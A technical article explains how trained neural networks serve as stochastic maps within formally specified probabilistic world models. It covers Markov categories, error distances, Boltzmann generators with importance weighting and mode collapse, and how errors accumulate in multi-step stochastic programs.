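# Trained neural networks as components of formally specified probabilistic world models

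## Trained networks as stochastic maps

A probabilistic world model is a mathematical description of how some part of the world changes. Given the present state and an action, it assigns a probability to each possible next state. Modellers usually build one from smaller parts. They can write some parts by hand, from the laws of physics or a table of failure rates. When nobody has a usable formula for a part, such as what a camera will record from a runway, they train a neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, which a training algorithm tunes until the outputs fit recorded data.

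Unlike a hand-written rule, a trained network is a long list of numbers whose meaning is not clear from reading them. Before a proof about the whole model can include the network, someone has to specify which probability distributions the numbers represent and how far those distributions are from the ones the modeller wanted.

### A machine, a microphone and an alarm

A factory machine is either intact or worn, and each day an operator either runs it or services it. An engineer writes the wear rule by hand from maintenance records. An intact machine that runs ends the day worn with probability 0.2, a worn machine that runs stays worn, and a serviced machine ends the day intact.

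The sound picked up by a microphone next to the machine is harder to model. There is no formula for the noise of a worn bearing, so the engineer trains a network on recordings. The network takes the machine's condition and some random numbers and produces a one-second recording. A fixed rule sets off an alarm whenever the recording is louder than some limit. Suppose that 90 per cent of the generated recordings for a worn machine exceed the limit, against 10 per cent for an intact one. How likely is the alarm for a machine that was intact this morning and has now run for a day?

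### Stochastic maps and how they combine

A stochastic map, or Markov kernel, from a set X to a set Y assigns to each input x a probability distribution over outputs y. When both sets are finite, it is a table of nonnegative numbers f(y | x) that add up to 1 for each x. Fritz (2019), in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels*, suggests thinking of it as a "noisy map". On continuous spaces, the probability k(B | x) must also be a measurable function of x for every event B in Y, so that one can average it over inputs. An ordinary function is a stochastic map that puts all the probability on one output for each input, and a probability distribution is a stochastic map with only one possible input.

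Composition means feeding a sample from one map into the next and averaging over the value in between. For finite sets this is the Chapman–Kolmogorov formula:

(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x)

In the factory, f is the wear rule and g is the detector, meaning the recording network followed by the loudness limit. The value in between is the machine's condition:

P(alarm) = 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26

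The formula is the same however the engineer obtained each table. The detector's 0.9 also comes from a composition, as an average over every recording the network might produce for a worn machine. Recordings form a continuous space, so an integral replaces the sum, but an engineer can simulate the model without evaluating it. *Stochastic Neural Network Symmetrisation in Markov Categories* (Cornish, 2024) describes composition as a sampling procedure: draw Y from the first map, draw Z from the second map given Y, then return Z and discard Y.

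The remaining three operations are parallel composition, copying and discarding. Running two maps in parallel means drawing from each independently, so the probabilities multiply: (f ⊗ g)(x, y | a, b) = f(x | a) g(y | b). Copying takes a value x to the pair (x, x) and adds no randomness. Discarding one half of a random pair leaves the marginal distribution of the other half.

Using a world model also requires something to choose the actions. Zuyuan Zhang (2026), in *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning*, writes the transition as a stochastic map from state and action to next state, and the policy (the rule for choosing actions) as a stochastic map from state to action. Joining them means copying the current state, then sending one copy to the policy and the other directly to the transition. Zhang takes this approach because modern decision systems consist of modules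 such as perception maps, controllers and safety monitors, and a description of the whole system alone gives little help in judging whether a single module can be replaced safely.

### Markov categories and string diagrams

These operations obey algebraic laws. Copying a value and then discarding one of the copies leaves the value unchanged. Running a map and discarding its output is equivalent to discarding its input. Fritz, building on work by Golubtsov and by Cho and Jacobs, takes laws of this kind as axioms. A Markov category is any system of objects and maps that has sequential and parallel composition, copying and discarding, and that satisfies the axioms. Tables between finite sets form a Markov category, as do linear maps with added Gaussian noise and Markov kernels between general measurable spaces. Multivalued functions between finite sets also form one, although they record only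 which outputs are possible and contain no probabilities.

A theorem that follows from the axioms holds in all of these settings. Fritz compares working directly with measure theory to programming in machine code, and using the axioms to programming in a higher-level language. For a model with trained parts, this means that a proof about how the parts are connected does not require analyzing their internals. However, the axioms alone do not define a distance between maps, so they cannot express that a network is nearly right. Some familiar operations also need further axioms. For example, conditional distributions, which Bayesian inference relies on, exist for finite tables and Gaussian maps but not for measurable spaces in general.

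The usual notation is the string diagram, in which boxes are maps, wires carry values between them, and a dot marks where a wire splits into copies. Cornish reads such a diagram as a generative process, with time running up the page. In the factory diagram, two wires, condition and action, enter a box for the wear rule. One wire leaves it, passes through the recording network and the loudness limit, and ends as an alarm. The same notation works for mixtures of learned and fixed parts. *A Pattern Language for Machine Learning Tasks* (Fan, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) uses white boxes for components with no learnable parameters. One of its examples is the variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses data to a short code and reconstructs it. A deterministic encoder network outputs a mean and a variance, a fixed sampling step draws a code from the Gaussian with those parameters,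 and a deterministic decoder network turns the code back into data.

### Where the randomness comes in

A trained neural network with fixed weights is normally a deterministic function, so anyone who uses it as a stochastic map has to add the randomness.

Language models, which continue a text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, add it at the end. Yifan Zhang (2025), in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling*, splits one step of such a model into three maps:

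- The embedding turns the text so far into a sequence of vectors.
- The backbone, usually a transformer, turns that sequence into a single vector, the hidden state.
- The head computes a score for each token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The embedding, backbone and head are all deterministic. The head outputs a distribution over tokens, and drawing a token from it is the only random step. The composite of these steps is a stochastic map from texts to tokens. Appending each drawn token to the text and applying the map again produces longer passages, whose probability is the product of the token probabilities at each step.

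When a network's output is sampled, its weights alone do not determine the stochastic map. Users often sample at a "temperature" other than 1, which changes the probabilities before the draw. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.988 and 0.012. A guarantee about the network at temperature 1 therefore does not apply to the same network at 0.5.

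The recording network in the factory is a deterministic function f(x, U) of the condition x and a random input U. Cornish treats the function and its noise as one object, a stochastic neural network, whose distribution at x is the distribution of f(x, U). In a shorter overview, *Neural Network Symmetrisation in Concrete Settings* (2024), Cornish remarks that most Markov kernels of interest arise in this way, with deterministic functions as the case in which U is constant. Sampling from such a network is easy, but computing the probability of a particular recording requires accounting for every noise value that leads to it, which is feasible only for some architectures.

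In principle, this form can represent any stochastic map between standard Borel spaces, a broad class that includes finite sets, the whole numbers and Euclidean space. For every such map k, the noise outsourcing lemma gives a measurable function g such that g(x, U) has exactly the distribution k(· | x) when U is uniform between 0 and 1.

*The Aldous–Hoover Theorem in Categorical Probability* (2024) gives a short proof. One first encodes the outputs as real numbers, which is always possible for these spaces, and then takes the quantile function:

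g(x, u) = the smallest s for which k((−∞, s] | x) ≥ u

The probability that g(x, U) is at most s then equals k((−∞, s] | x). In the alarm example, 0 means silence and 1 means alarm. For a worn machine, g is 0 when u ≤ 0.1 and 1 when u > 0.1. For an intact machine, the threshold is 0.9.

The lemma shows only that a suitable function exists. The function g for the alarm has jumps, and *Generative Modeling* (2025), a review, notes that such jumps can complicate approximation by a smooth network. One noise variable is enough even when the output has many dimensions, but Shen, Guo and Bach (2026) warn in *Generalized Engression Models* that the function may then be highly discontinuous. They prove that a continuous function exists if the outcomes are continuous, their joint density is strictly positive and continuous, and their marginal densities are finite and continuous.

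For yes-or-no outcomes, a single component combines a trained network, which produces a continuous number, with a fixed, hand-written function that takes the number's sign. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so ordinary gradient training would get no signal through it. Adding a random perturbation just before the sign is taken makes the average loss smooth. Training requires samples from the model but no formula for its probabilities. The loss is the average distance between a real outcome and a generated one, minus half the average distance between two generated ones. If the network can represent the true distribution, only that distribution minimises the loss.

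The function g is also not unique, because many functions denote the same stochastic map. For example, replacing u by 1 − u changes the output for many noise values but does not change the map. Comparing two generators seed by seed is therefore a poor way to tell whether they denote the same map.

Composition assumes that each component draws fresh noise, which is easy to violate in software. Fritz makes this assumption explicit for Gaussian maps, where the noise in one map is independent of the noise in the next. Suppose a programmer gives the wear rule and the detector the same random number u. By the quantile recipe, the machine is worn when u is above 0.8. Every worn machine then sets off the alarm, because u is also above 0.1, and no intact machine does, because u is below 0.9. The alarm probability is therefore 0.2 instead of the formula's 0.26, and false alarms never occur, even though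 each component would still pass any test run on it alone.

### Copying a sample and running a component twice

A related mistake concerns the copying operation. Put two alarm lamps in the control room and consider three ways to wire them:

| Wiring | Each lamp lights | Both light | Lamps disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector output, copied to both lamps | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Two independent detector runs on one machine | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
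| Two separate machines, each with its own detector | 0.26 | 0.068 | 0.385 |

The middle row comes from averaging over the shared condition: 0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.17. Looking at a single lamp does not reveal which wiring is in place. In a string diagram, the three wirings differ in whether the dot is after the detector, before it, or absent.

Fritz uses this difference to define determinism. A map is deterministic if copying its output gives the same result as running it independently on two copies of the input. If an output falls in some event with probability p, both members of a copied pair fall in it with probability p, while the outputs of two independent runs both fall in it with probability p². These probabilities are equal only when p is 0 or 1. Yifan Zhang measures the gap by the KL divergence between the copied pair and the independent pair. For a map with finitely many outputs,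 this divergence equals the Shannon entropy of the output, a standard measure of uncertainty, and is about 0.33 nats for the detector on a worn machine. For continuous outputs, the divergence is generally infinite.

The distinction affects decisions. Suppose the operator services the machine the day after an alarm and runs it otherwise. The model must copy the machine's condition, sending one copy to the detector and using the other to compute the next day's wear. The probability that the machine is worn at the end of the second day is then 0.164. If a programmer instead reruns the wear rule to get a condition for the detector, the alarm no longer depends on the machine's actual condition, and the probability rises to 0.266.

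### Three distances that can disagree

Three measures are commonly used for how close a network's output distribution is to the correct one. Total variation distance is the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any one event. For finite sets it equals half the sum of |p(y) − q(y)|. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of two densities, taken under the first: Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)). It is not symmetric, and it is infinite if the first distribution gives positive probability to something that the second rules out. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so it depends on how far apart the outputs are as well as on their probabilities.

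Suppose a thermometer reads exactly 20 °C and there are two possible replacements for it. One always reads 20.01 °C. The other reads 20 °C 99 per cent of the time and 120 °C the rest of the time.

| Stand-in | Total variation | KL, true reading first | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20.01 °C | 1 | infinite | 0.01 °C |
| 20 °C with probability 0.99, otherwise 120 °C | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 °C |

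The slightly shifted thermometer is at the maximum total variation distance from the true one, but in Wasserstein distance it is a hundred times closer to the true one than the second stand-in is. Swapping the order in the KL divergence makes it infinite for the second stand-in too, because that stand-in can read 120 and the true thermometer never does.

The appropriate distance depends on how the output is used next. Total variation and KL divergence satisfy the data processing inequality, so passing two distributions through the same stochastic map cannot increase either one. Wasserstein distance can grow when, for example, the map is an alarm that goes off above 20.005 °C. The shifted thermometer, which is wrong by a hundredth of a degree, would set it off every time, while the true one never would. The factory model has a similar threshold after its trained component, so a small Wasserstein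 error in the recordings would not by itself bound the error in the alarm. Total variation and KL divergence also satisfy TV² ≤ KL/2, so if the KL divergence is 0.01, the two distributions' probabilities for any event differ by at most about 0.07. Even a tiny total variation distance does not bound the KL divergence, which can still be infinite.

### Meaning, closeness and inputs

The claim that a network "matches" a reference model (the formally specified distribution or map used for comparison) conflates three separate issues.

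The same trained weights can define different stochastic maps, depending on the temperature or noise source. Some networks output the parameters of a distribution, while others output a sample from it. A theorem that requires a formula for the probability of each output does not apply to a network that can only produce samples.

Closeness is a separate matter, and stating it requires a distance and a reference. The reference may be a formula, a computationally intensive simulator, or the unknown process behind a data set. In the last case, one cannot compute the distance exactly and has to estimate or bound it from samples.

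The range of inputs over which the closeness holds is the most neglected of the three. The noise outsourcing lemma, in its form for stochastic maps, covers every input x, but training guarantees much less. Yifan Zhang restates the standard result that training a language model to give high probability to the next token in its data amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the data's distribution and the model's, averaged over the contexts in the data. If the average reaches zero, the two distributions agree for almost every context that the data source produces, but they may still differ on contexts it never produces.

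In the factory example, a trained detector can have a low average KL divergence and still be badly wrong on worn machines. If the detector goes off with probability 0.1 on every machine, it is correct for intact machines, but the true probability for worn ones is 0.9. On a worn machine, the KL divergence is about 1.76 and the total variation distance is 0.8. If only one training recording in a thousand came from a worn machine, the average KL divergence is below 0.002, which would look like an excellent fit. When that detector is placed after the wear rule, where one machine in five is worn, the alarm probability is 0.10 instead of 0.26.

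## Boltzmann generators: a sampler with a known density

Nobody can compute how far a trained network is from an unknown process such as the one behind the microphone recordings. For a molecule at a fixed temperature, physics supplies the reference model as a formula. A configuration x lists the three coordinates of every atom, and the Boltzmann distribution gives it the density

p(x) = exp(−U(x)/kT) / Z

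Here U(x) is the potential energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Low-energy configurations are the most probable. Dividing by Z, the integral of exp(−U(x)/kT) over all configurations, makes the total probability 1. A computer can evaluate U(x) for any configuration, but computing Z is infeasible for all but the simplest systems, so the density is usually known only up to a constant factor.

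Drawing samples is hard even with the formula. Chemists usually run molecular dynamics, which simulates the motion of the atoms in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds). A molecule can stay in one stable shape for a very long time before it crosses an energy barrier into another. Successive samples are then nearly identical, and a run can end before reaching a shape in which the molecule spends half its time. In 2019, Frank Noé and colleagues introduced an alternative, the Boltzmann generator, in which a trained network draws independent configurations and the energy formula is then used to correct them. If the network also takes the molecule's chemical sequence as an input, it is a stochastic map from sequences to shapes.

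### Normalizing flows

The correction requires q(x), the density with which the network itself produces the configuration x. Most Boltzmann generators obtain it from a normalizing flow, an invertible network f that turns Gaussian noise z into a configuration x = f(z). Tan, Bose and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Equilibrium Sampling with Sequential Boltzmann Generators*, state the change-of-variables formula:

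log q(x) = log ρ(z) − log |det J(z)|

ρ is the density of the noise, and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches a small volume around z. Stretching spreads the same probability over more space, so the density falls by that factor. In one dimension, take f(z) = 3z + 1. The noise value 0, where the Gaussian density is 0.399, goes to x = 1, and the density there is 0.399/3 = 0.133.

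Computing the determinant for an arbitrary network with thousands of outputs takes a lot of computation. Designers of flows therefore arrange each layer so that each output depends only on the corresponding input and earlier inputs. The Jacobian then has zeros on one side of the diagonal, and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. TarFlow, an architecture that several of the systems below use, shifts and rescales each block of coordinates by amounts that a transformer computes from the earlier blocks, so the log-determinant is a sum of the scale terms. Every layer also has to be invertible. Rindtorff and Tong (2026) note in *Prefix-Conditioned Boltzmann Generators* that this restricts the choice of architecture and can make distributions with well-separated peaks hard to represent.

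### Importance weights and sample efficiency

A Boltzmann generator estimates the average of some property φ, such as the distance between two atoms, in three steps:

1. Draw N configurations from the flow and record q(xᵢ) for each.
2. Compute the energy of each configuration and its importance weight, wᵢ = exp(−U(xᵢ)/kT) / q(xᵢ).
3. Report Σ wᵢ φ(xᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

Configurations that the flow produces too rarely get large weights, and those it produces too often get small ones. Strictly, each weight should also be divided by Z, but Z is the same for all samples and cancels in step 3, which is called the self-normalized estimator. Grenioux, OuYang and Wu (2026) state in *Bridging Stochastic Flow Maps and Boltzmann Generators with Normalizing Flows* that this estimator is generally biased for any finite number of samples, but converges to the true average provided that the flow can produce every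 configuration the target can. The plain average of the weights estimates Z, and −log Z is the free energy in units of kT.

Sample efficiency measures how uneven the weights are:

efficiency = (Σ wᵢ)² / (N Σ wᵢ²)

The efficiency is 1 when all the weights are equal and close to 1/N when one sample carries nearly all the weight. Multiplying it by N gives roughly the number of independent draws from the target that would be as informative as the N weighted samples.

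### Two wells

Suppose a molecule has two stable shapes, corresponding to a left and a right energy well, each with probability 0.5. A flow reproduces the configurations within each well perfectly, but 90 per cent of its draws fall in the left well and 10 per cent in the right. With Z divided out, each draw has weight 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 on the left and 0.5/0.1 = 5 on the right. Among 1,000 draws, the roughly 900 on the left and 100 on the right each have a combined weight of about 500, so the corrected probability of each well is 0.5. The efficiency is 1/(0.9 × 0.56² + 0.1 × 5²) ≈ 0.36, which gives the 1,000 draws an effective sample size of about 360.

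If the flow never produces a sample in the right well, every weight is 0.5, the efficiency is 100 per cent, and the corrected probability of the right well is 0.

A flow that enters the right well once in 10,000 draws satisfies the condition for convergence, but its long-run efficiency is only 0.04 per cent. Nine out of ten batches of 1,000 draws contain no visit to the right well, and the efficiency computed from such a batch is 100 per cent. When a batch contains one visit, that sample has a weight of 5,000 and each of the others has a weight of 0.5. The computed efficiency then falls to 0.12 per cent, and the estimated probability of the right well rises to 0.91.

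| Visits, left : right | Long-run efficiency | Right well before correction | Right well after correction | Average weight as a share of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 : 10 | 36% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 99.99 : 0.01 | 0.04% | 0.0001 | 0.5, given enough draws | 1 |
| 100 : 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A larger world model usually needs a single configuration to pass on, not an average. One can draw a batch from the flow and pick one member with probability proportional to its weight. This procedure is a stochastic map whose output distribution depends on the batch size and matches the reference model only as the batch size goes to infinity. With the 90:10 flow, the pick lands in the right-hand well with probability 0.10 for a batch of one, 0.38 for a batch of ten and 0.49 for a batch of a hundred.

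### Wells that the sampler misses

In machine learning, a mode is a separate region of high probability, and losing one is called mode collapse. Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that the two-well result is general. A sampler that copies the target exactly on some of its modes and misses the rest has an efficiency of 1 at every sample size, however much probability it misses. If the copy's log-density is only within δ of the correct one, the efficiency is still at least e^(−4δ), a bound that does not depend on the missing probability. Xu also measured the effect on a target made of eight Gaussian clusters in 16 dimensions. A sampler that covered one cluster had an efficiency of about 0.99 while missing 87 per cent of the probability. Trained flows that found two clusters had efficiencies between 0.91 and 0.97 while missing 78 to 87 per cent.

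Xu had trained those flows from the energy alone by minimising the reverse KL divergence, which puts the network's distribution first. For the flow that never enters the right well, this divergence is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The loss averages only over the network's own samples, so it provides no information about the region the network never visits. The forward KL divergence, which puts the target distribution first, is infinite for the same flow. *Detecting and Mitigating Mode-Collapse for Flow-based Sampling of Lattice Field Theories* (2023) compares the two objectives on models of a physical field defined on a grid. Mode collapse became more severe on larger grids, and forward training scaled better.

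However, forward training needs samples from the target, and a simulation that never crossed the barrier cannot supply them. Tan, Bose and colleagues took the training data for most of their peptides (short chains of amino acids) from the first microsecond of a single simulation, and warn that this data may lack some stable states.

Samples from the target would also correct the efficiency estimate. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) describes a version that averages p/q over target samples and takes the reciprocal. This again gives 0.36 for the 90:10 flow, but it gives 0 for the flow that never enters the right well, because q is zero at every target sample from that well. Vaitl and Klein (2025), in *Path Gradients after Flow Matching*, caution that both versions have high variance and can overstate performance when there are few samples.

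If another method supplies a value for Z, one can compare it with the average weight. In the table above, the average weight of the 100:0 flow is half of Z, which reveals the missing well. The average weight of the 90:10 flow equals Z, so the comparison does not reveal that the flow's raw proportions are badly off. The efficiency does the opposite, revealing the wrong proportions but not the missing well. In Xu's tests, a reference method based on Z gave a missing probability of zero while up to 64 per cent of the probability was in the wrong proportions.

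Xu's own check searches the energy landscape from many random starting points, estimates the probability of each well from the curvature at its bottom, and compares the result with the share of the sampler's draws that land there. On artificial targets with known answers, it estimated the missing probability to within 0.001, using 2.7 per cent as much computation as training the sampler. It worked less well on a cluster of 13 atoms, where rotating the whole cluster leaves the energy unchanged and the curvature formula fails. The search can also miss a well that few starting points lead to, and Xu proves that no finite number of energy evaluations can rule out an unseen one. *Mode Coverage in Normalizing Flow Boltzmann Generators via Log-Ratio Variation* (2026) pairs the efficiency with a measure of how well the flow covers a separately generated reference set. That measure has the same limit,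 since it checks only the modes in the reference set.

Many researchers make the problem worse by clipping the largest 0.2 per cent of the weights to stabilise their averages. In a batch of 10,000 draws, this affects 20 samples. For the flow that enters the right well once in 10,000 draws, those 20 would include the only visits to it. Clipping would return the efficiency to nearly 100 per cent and the estimated probability of the right well to nearly zero. Rindtorff and Tong report unclipped figures when they study how quality scales, and call the efficiency a necessary but not sufficient indicator.

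### Emulators

A Boltzmann emulator uses a similar network but does not weight its samples. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Coarse-Grained Boltzmann Generators* that its accuracy therefore depends entirely on the learned distribution. Learning a good one takes long, unbiased simulations, which are hard to obtain. In their experiments, they trained a flow on a short, biased simulation of alanine dipeptide, a small peptide. The bias made the simulation cross barriers faster. The flow's raw samples deviated visibly from the reference but agreed with it closely after weighting.

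The attraction of emulators is scale. Tan, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Sampling with Transferable Normalizing Flows*, explain that emulators give up efficient density evaluation in return for architectures that can learn from very large data sets. The same paper introduces PROSE, a flow with 285 million parameters, and compares it with the emulator BioEmu on peptides that were not in PROSE's training data. The authors measured Wasserstein distances, in a variant that averages squared distances, to long reference simulations:

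| Peptide length | Energy: BioEmu | Energy: PROSE, weighted | Bond rotation angles: BioEmu | Bond rotation angles: PROSE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 amino acids | 45.3 | 0.37 | 1.21 | 0.21 |
| 4 amino acids | 90.1 | 0.93 | 2.04 | 0.75 |
| 8 amino acids | 193.9 | 10.0 | 4.64 | 2.46 |

The energy is very sensitive to tiny errors in bond lengths, but these errors have little effect on the overall shape. The gap is far smaller for the rotation angles, which describe the shape. BioEmu's training data also did not match the test conditions, so the comparison is not quite like for like.

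### What each kind of network supplies

Whether a sampler can be corrected in this way depends on what its architecture reveals about q(x).

| Network | What it supplies for a given output |
|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | Nothing beyond the sample |
| Variational autoencoder | A lower bound on log q(x) |
| Autoregressive model | The exact value, as a product of conditional probabilities |
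| Normalizing flow | The exact value, by change of variables |
| Continuous flow | The value from a differential equation, up to numerical error |
| Diffusion model | The value for a related deterministic sampler |

A GAN consists of a generator and a second network trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. Training never computes a density. If the noise has fewer dimensions than the output, the outputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface and have no density in the full output space.

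In a variational autoencoder, many values of the hidden variables can lead to the same output, and q(x) is an integral over all of them. The encoder gives a lower bound on log q(x). Using this bound in place of log q(x) makes the weights too large, by a factor that varies from sample to sample and so does not cancel. Weighting the output and the hidden variables jointly is valid but less efficient. *Scalable Boltzmann Generators for equilibrium sampling of large-scale materials* (Schebek, Noé and Rogal, 2025) does this with a flow that moves an auxiliary copy of every particle alongside the real one. For an ice crystal of 64 particles, the joint weights had an efficiency of 65 per cent. Integrating out the auxiliary particles raised it to 83 per cent.

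Autoregressive models do not need to be invertible. Rehman, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Boltzmann Generators*, divide space into small cells and train a network to predict the cell of each coordinate in turn, much as a language model predicts tokens. The density is the product of these probabilities divided by the volume of the combined cell. It is exact, though constant within each cell. If the user samples at a temperature setting other than 1, the weights must use the altered probabilities. The authors report better results than with flows on all their benchmarks, particularly on larger peptides such as the ten-amino-acid chignolin.

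A continuous flow moves each configuration along a velocity field v defined by a network. The log-density changes along the path by minus the integral of the divergence of v, so computing it requires solving a differential equation numerically. Grenioux, Galliano and colleagues (2026), in *Boltzmann generators for amorphous particle systems*, found that the numerical error mattered when they sampled two-dimensional models of glass-forming mixtures with up to 44 particles. At low temperature, the weights computed by solving the equation forwards and backwards differed by about 10 per cent on average, although they would be identical in exact arithmetic. The corrected mean energy settled slightly above the true value. Drawing more samples does not remove this bias, and making the solver more precise soon requires too much computation.

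Diffusion models generate a sample by removing noise in many steps, and the usual sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step. A deterministic differential equation has the same output distribution if the network is perfect and the steps are infinitely small, and its density can be computed like that of a continuous flow. A real network is imperfect, so the two samplers produce different distributions, and the equation's density is the wrong denominator when weighting a sample from the noisy procedure. Grenioux, OuYang and Wu describe how to avoid this problem by weighting the whole path of intermediate states, whose density is available. They also discuss flow maps, networks that turn noise into a sample in a few large steps but no longer provide the sample's density. Some later methods train an extra output to predict that density, but errors in the prediction directly affect the weights,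 and drawing more samples does not remove them.

### Size, efficiency and cost

Efficiency tends to fall sharply as systems grow. If a molecule consisted of independent parts, their weights and efficiencies would both multiply. A network with 99 per cent efficiency on each part would have 37 per cent on a hundred parts and 0.004 per cent on a thousand. Real atoms interact, but recent systems show the same decline.

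| System | Sample efficiency | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential generator (Tan, Bose and colleagues) | 3–5% on peptides of up to six alanine units | Over ten times faster than a continuous flow on the largest of these |
| PROSE (Tan, Hassan and colleagues) | 19%, 7% and 1% on unseen peptides of 2, 4 and 8 amino acids | Draws proposals 4,000 times faster than the previous transferable generator |
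| Crystals (Schebek and colleagues) | 83% at 64 particles, 42% at 216, 1.8% at 512, 0.02% at 1,728 | About 4 GPU-days of training, against more than 330 for earlier models |
| Coarse-grained generator (Chen and colleagues) | 41–55% on alanine dipeptide, 12% on the six-unit alanine peptide | 0.47 hours for training and sampling, against 2.80 with all atoms |

The sequential generator moves the flow's samples through a series of intermediate energies that shift gradually from the flow's own log-density to the true energy, and it updates the weights along the way instead of applying them in a single step. On chignolin, which has 138 atoms, this reduced the distance between the sampled and reference energies from 12.0 to 3.6. Grenioux, OuYang and Wu later found that the gradual procedure did not consistently beat ordinary weighting.

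PROSE was trained on simulations of 21,700 peptides. On one unseen peptide with four amino acids, PROSE and molecular dynamics each had a budget of a million energy evaluations. Molecular dynamics explored one stable state, while PROSE found all four states that appeared in a reference run 5,000 times as long. This comparison can reveal missed modes directly, which the efficiency cannot, but only modes that the reference run reached.

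The 0.02 per cent figure for the largest ice crystal means that 50,000 samples are equivalent to about ten. Schebek and colleagues nevertheless obtained free energies within 0.001 kT per particle of the reference values for crystals of up to 1,000 particles. These results are compatible because the free energy depends on the logarithm of the average weight. At 1,000 particles, an error of 0.001 kT per particle means the average weight is wrong by a factor of about 2.7. Each model also generates displacements from one ideal crystal lattice, so it needs to sample only that crystal structure.

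Chen and colleagues reach high efficiencies by modelling only a few of the atoms, such as the backbone. There is no formula for the energy of these atoms alone, so a second network learns it from simulated forces. The weights then correct the samples towards the learned energy, so any error in that energy stays in the result. They compared two learned energies on alanine dipeptide. The one trained on long unbiased simulations gave the wrong proportions of the stable states, but its efficiency was 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the more accurate one.

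Grenioux, OuYang and Wu restore the density to flow maps and correct each transition separately. At every noise level, a flow proposes several clean configurations given the current noisy one. The method weights these by the Boltzmann formula and the known noise density, then draws the next, less noisy state from the weighted mixture. They prove a bound in which the transitions' errors add up along the chain. On chignolin, training took about 22 hours and drawing 10,000 samples took 38 to 47 minutes. The distance for bond rotation angles was 2.6 with the corrected transitions and 3.9 with ordinary weighting. On alanine dipeptide, ordinary weighting had the smaller distance, 0.24 compared with 1.05.

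In November 2026 Rindtorff and Tong extended the autoregressive approach to 640 million parameters. They describe the molecule and its surroundings in a text prompt. They report the highest efficiencies so far on unseen peptides of up to 157 atoms. They also trained 130 smaller models to study scaling, and found that sampling quality rose with computing power and fell with the number of atoms.

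## A stochastic program with trained steps: how errors add up

A Boltzmann generator replaces a single distribution with a trained network. A world model that covers thirty days applies its daily step thirty times, each time starting from the previous step's output. Small errors in the step may cancel, add up or grow, and we can't tell which by testing the step on its own.

In *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, Amico, Jelinčič and colleagues (2026) study this question for the chips their company, Extropic, designs, which are made of random bits. A user writes a program as a network of stochastic maps, and a training procedure replaces each map with one that the chip can sample. In most of their examples, the original program defines every step exactly, so it serves as the reference model for each step and for the whole program. They ran all the experiments in software that simulates the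 chip.

### Turning a rule into a trained step

Each random bit is a spin with the value +1 or −1. A group of spins has the energy

E(s) = −Σ J_ij s_i s_j − Σ h_i s_i

The coupling J_ij sets how strongly two spins tend to agree, and the bias h_i favours one value of a single spin. Left alone, the group settles into the Boltzmann distribution, with probabilities proportional to exp(−E). The couplings and biases are trained parameters, whereas physics fixes the energy of a molecule. Such a group is a Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network.

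A Boltzmann distribution has no inputs or outputs, so the designers divide the spins into input, hidden and output groups. The chip holds the input spins fixed and repeatedly redraws each of the others given the current values of its neighbours, a procedure called Gibbs sampling. It then reads the output spins and ignores the hidden ones. This produces a stochastic map from inputs to outputs, which Amico and colleagues call a thermodynamic kernel.

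The smallest kernel has one input, one output and one coupling J. Its output equals its input with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2J)), which is 0.9 when J is 1.1. When J is 3, about one output in 400 is wrong, and a perfect copy would need an infinite coupling. The chip limits the size of its couplings, so every possible output of a kernel has a nonzero probability.

Training has up to three stages:

1. Fit each kernel to its own reference step, by minimising the KL divergence from the reference step to the kernel, averaged over some distribution of inputs. For small kernels the computer evaluates this exactly. For large ones it compares two simulations, one with the output spins fixed to a reference sample and one with them free, and adjusts the couplings to bring the two closer.
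2. Retrain each kernel on the inputs that it receives inside the program. This is context matching.
3. Run the whole program, score the result, and adjust all the kernels together to improve the score, using a method called REINFORCE. The score gives a very noisy training signal, so this stage works only once the program is already roughly right.

### Errors that add and errors that fade

Let q_t be the reference distribution after t steps and q̃_t the distribution that the trained program produces, with the same starting distribution for both. Write P for the reference step and P̃ for the trained one. The difference after t steps splits into two parts:

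q̃_t − q_t = P(q̃_{t−1} − q_{t−1}) + (P̃ − P) q̃_{t−1}

The first part is the earlier error, carried through the reference step. The second is the new error from applying two different steps to the same inputs. A stochastic map cannot increase total variation distance, so the first part is no larger than the distance one step earlier. If the new error is at most e at every step, the distance after n steps is at most n × e. A step error of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.30 after 30 steps.

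Many steps also shrink the earlier error. Suppose two models run the factory machine every day, with its 0.2 chance of wear, one starting from a machine that is certainly intact and the other from one that is certainly worn. The total variation distance between them is 1 at the start, 0.8 after one day and 0.64 after two. The contraction factor r is the largest ratio of the distance after a step to the distance before it, over all pairs of starting distributions. For this rule r = 0.8, and the errors form a geometric series:

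distance after n steps ≤ e(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) < e/(1 − r)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.8, the distance stays below 0.05 however long the program runs. A step contracts when it loses some of the information in its input. A step that must preserve something exactly, such as a count, has r = 1, so only the bound that grows with n applies.

Both bounds apply to the full set of outputs. If a user keeps only the runs in which an event of probability p₀ occurs, the error can grow by a factor of up to 1/p₀. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) applies this known result to changing environments.

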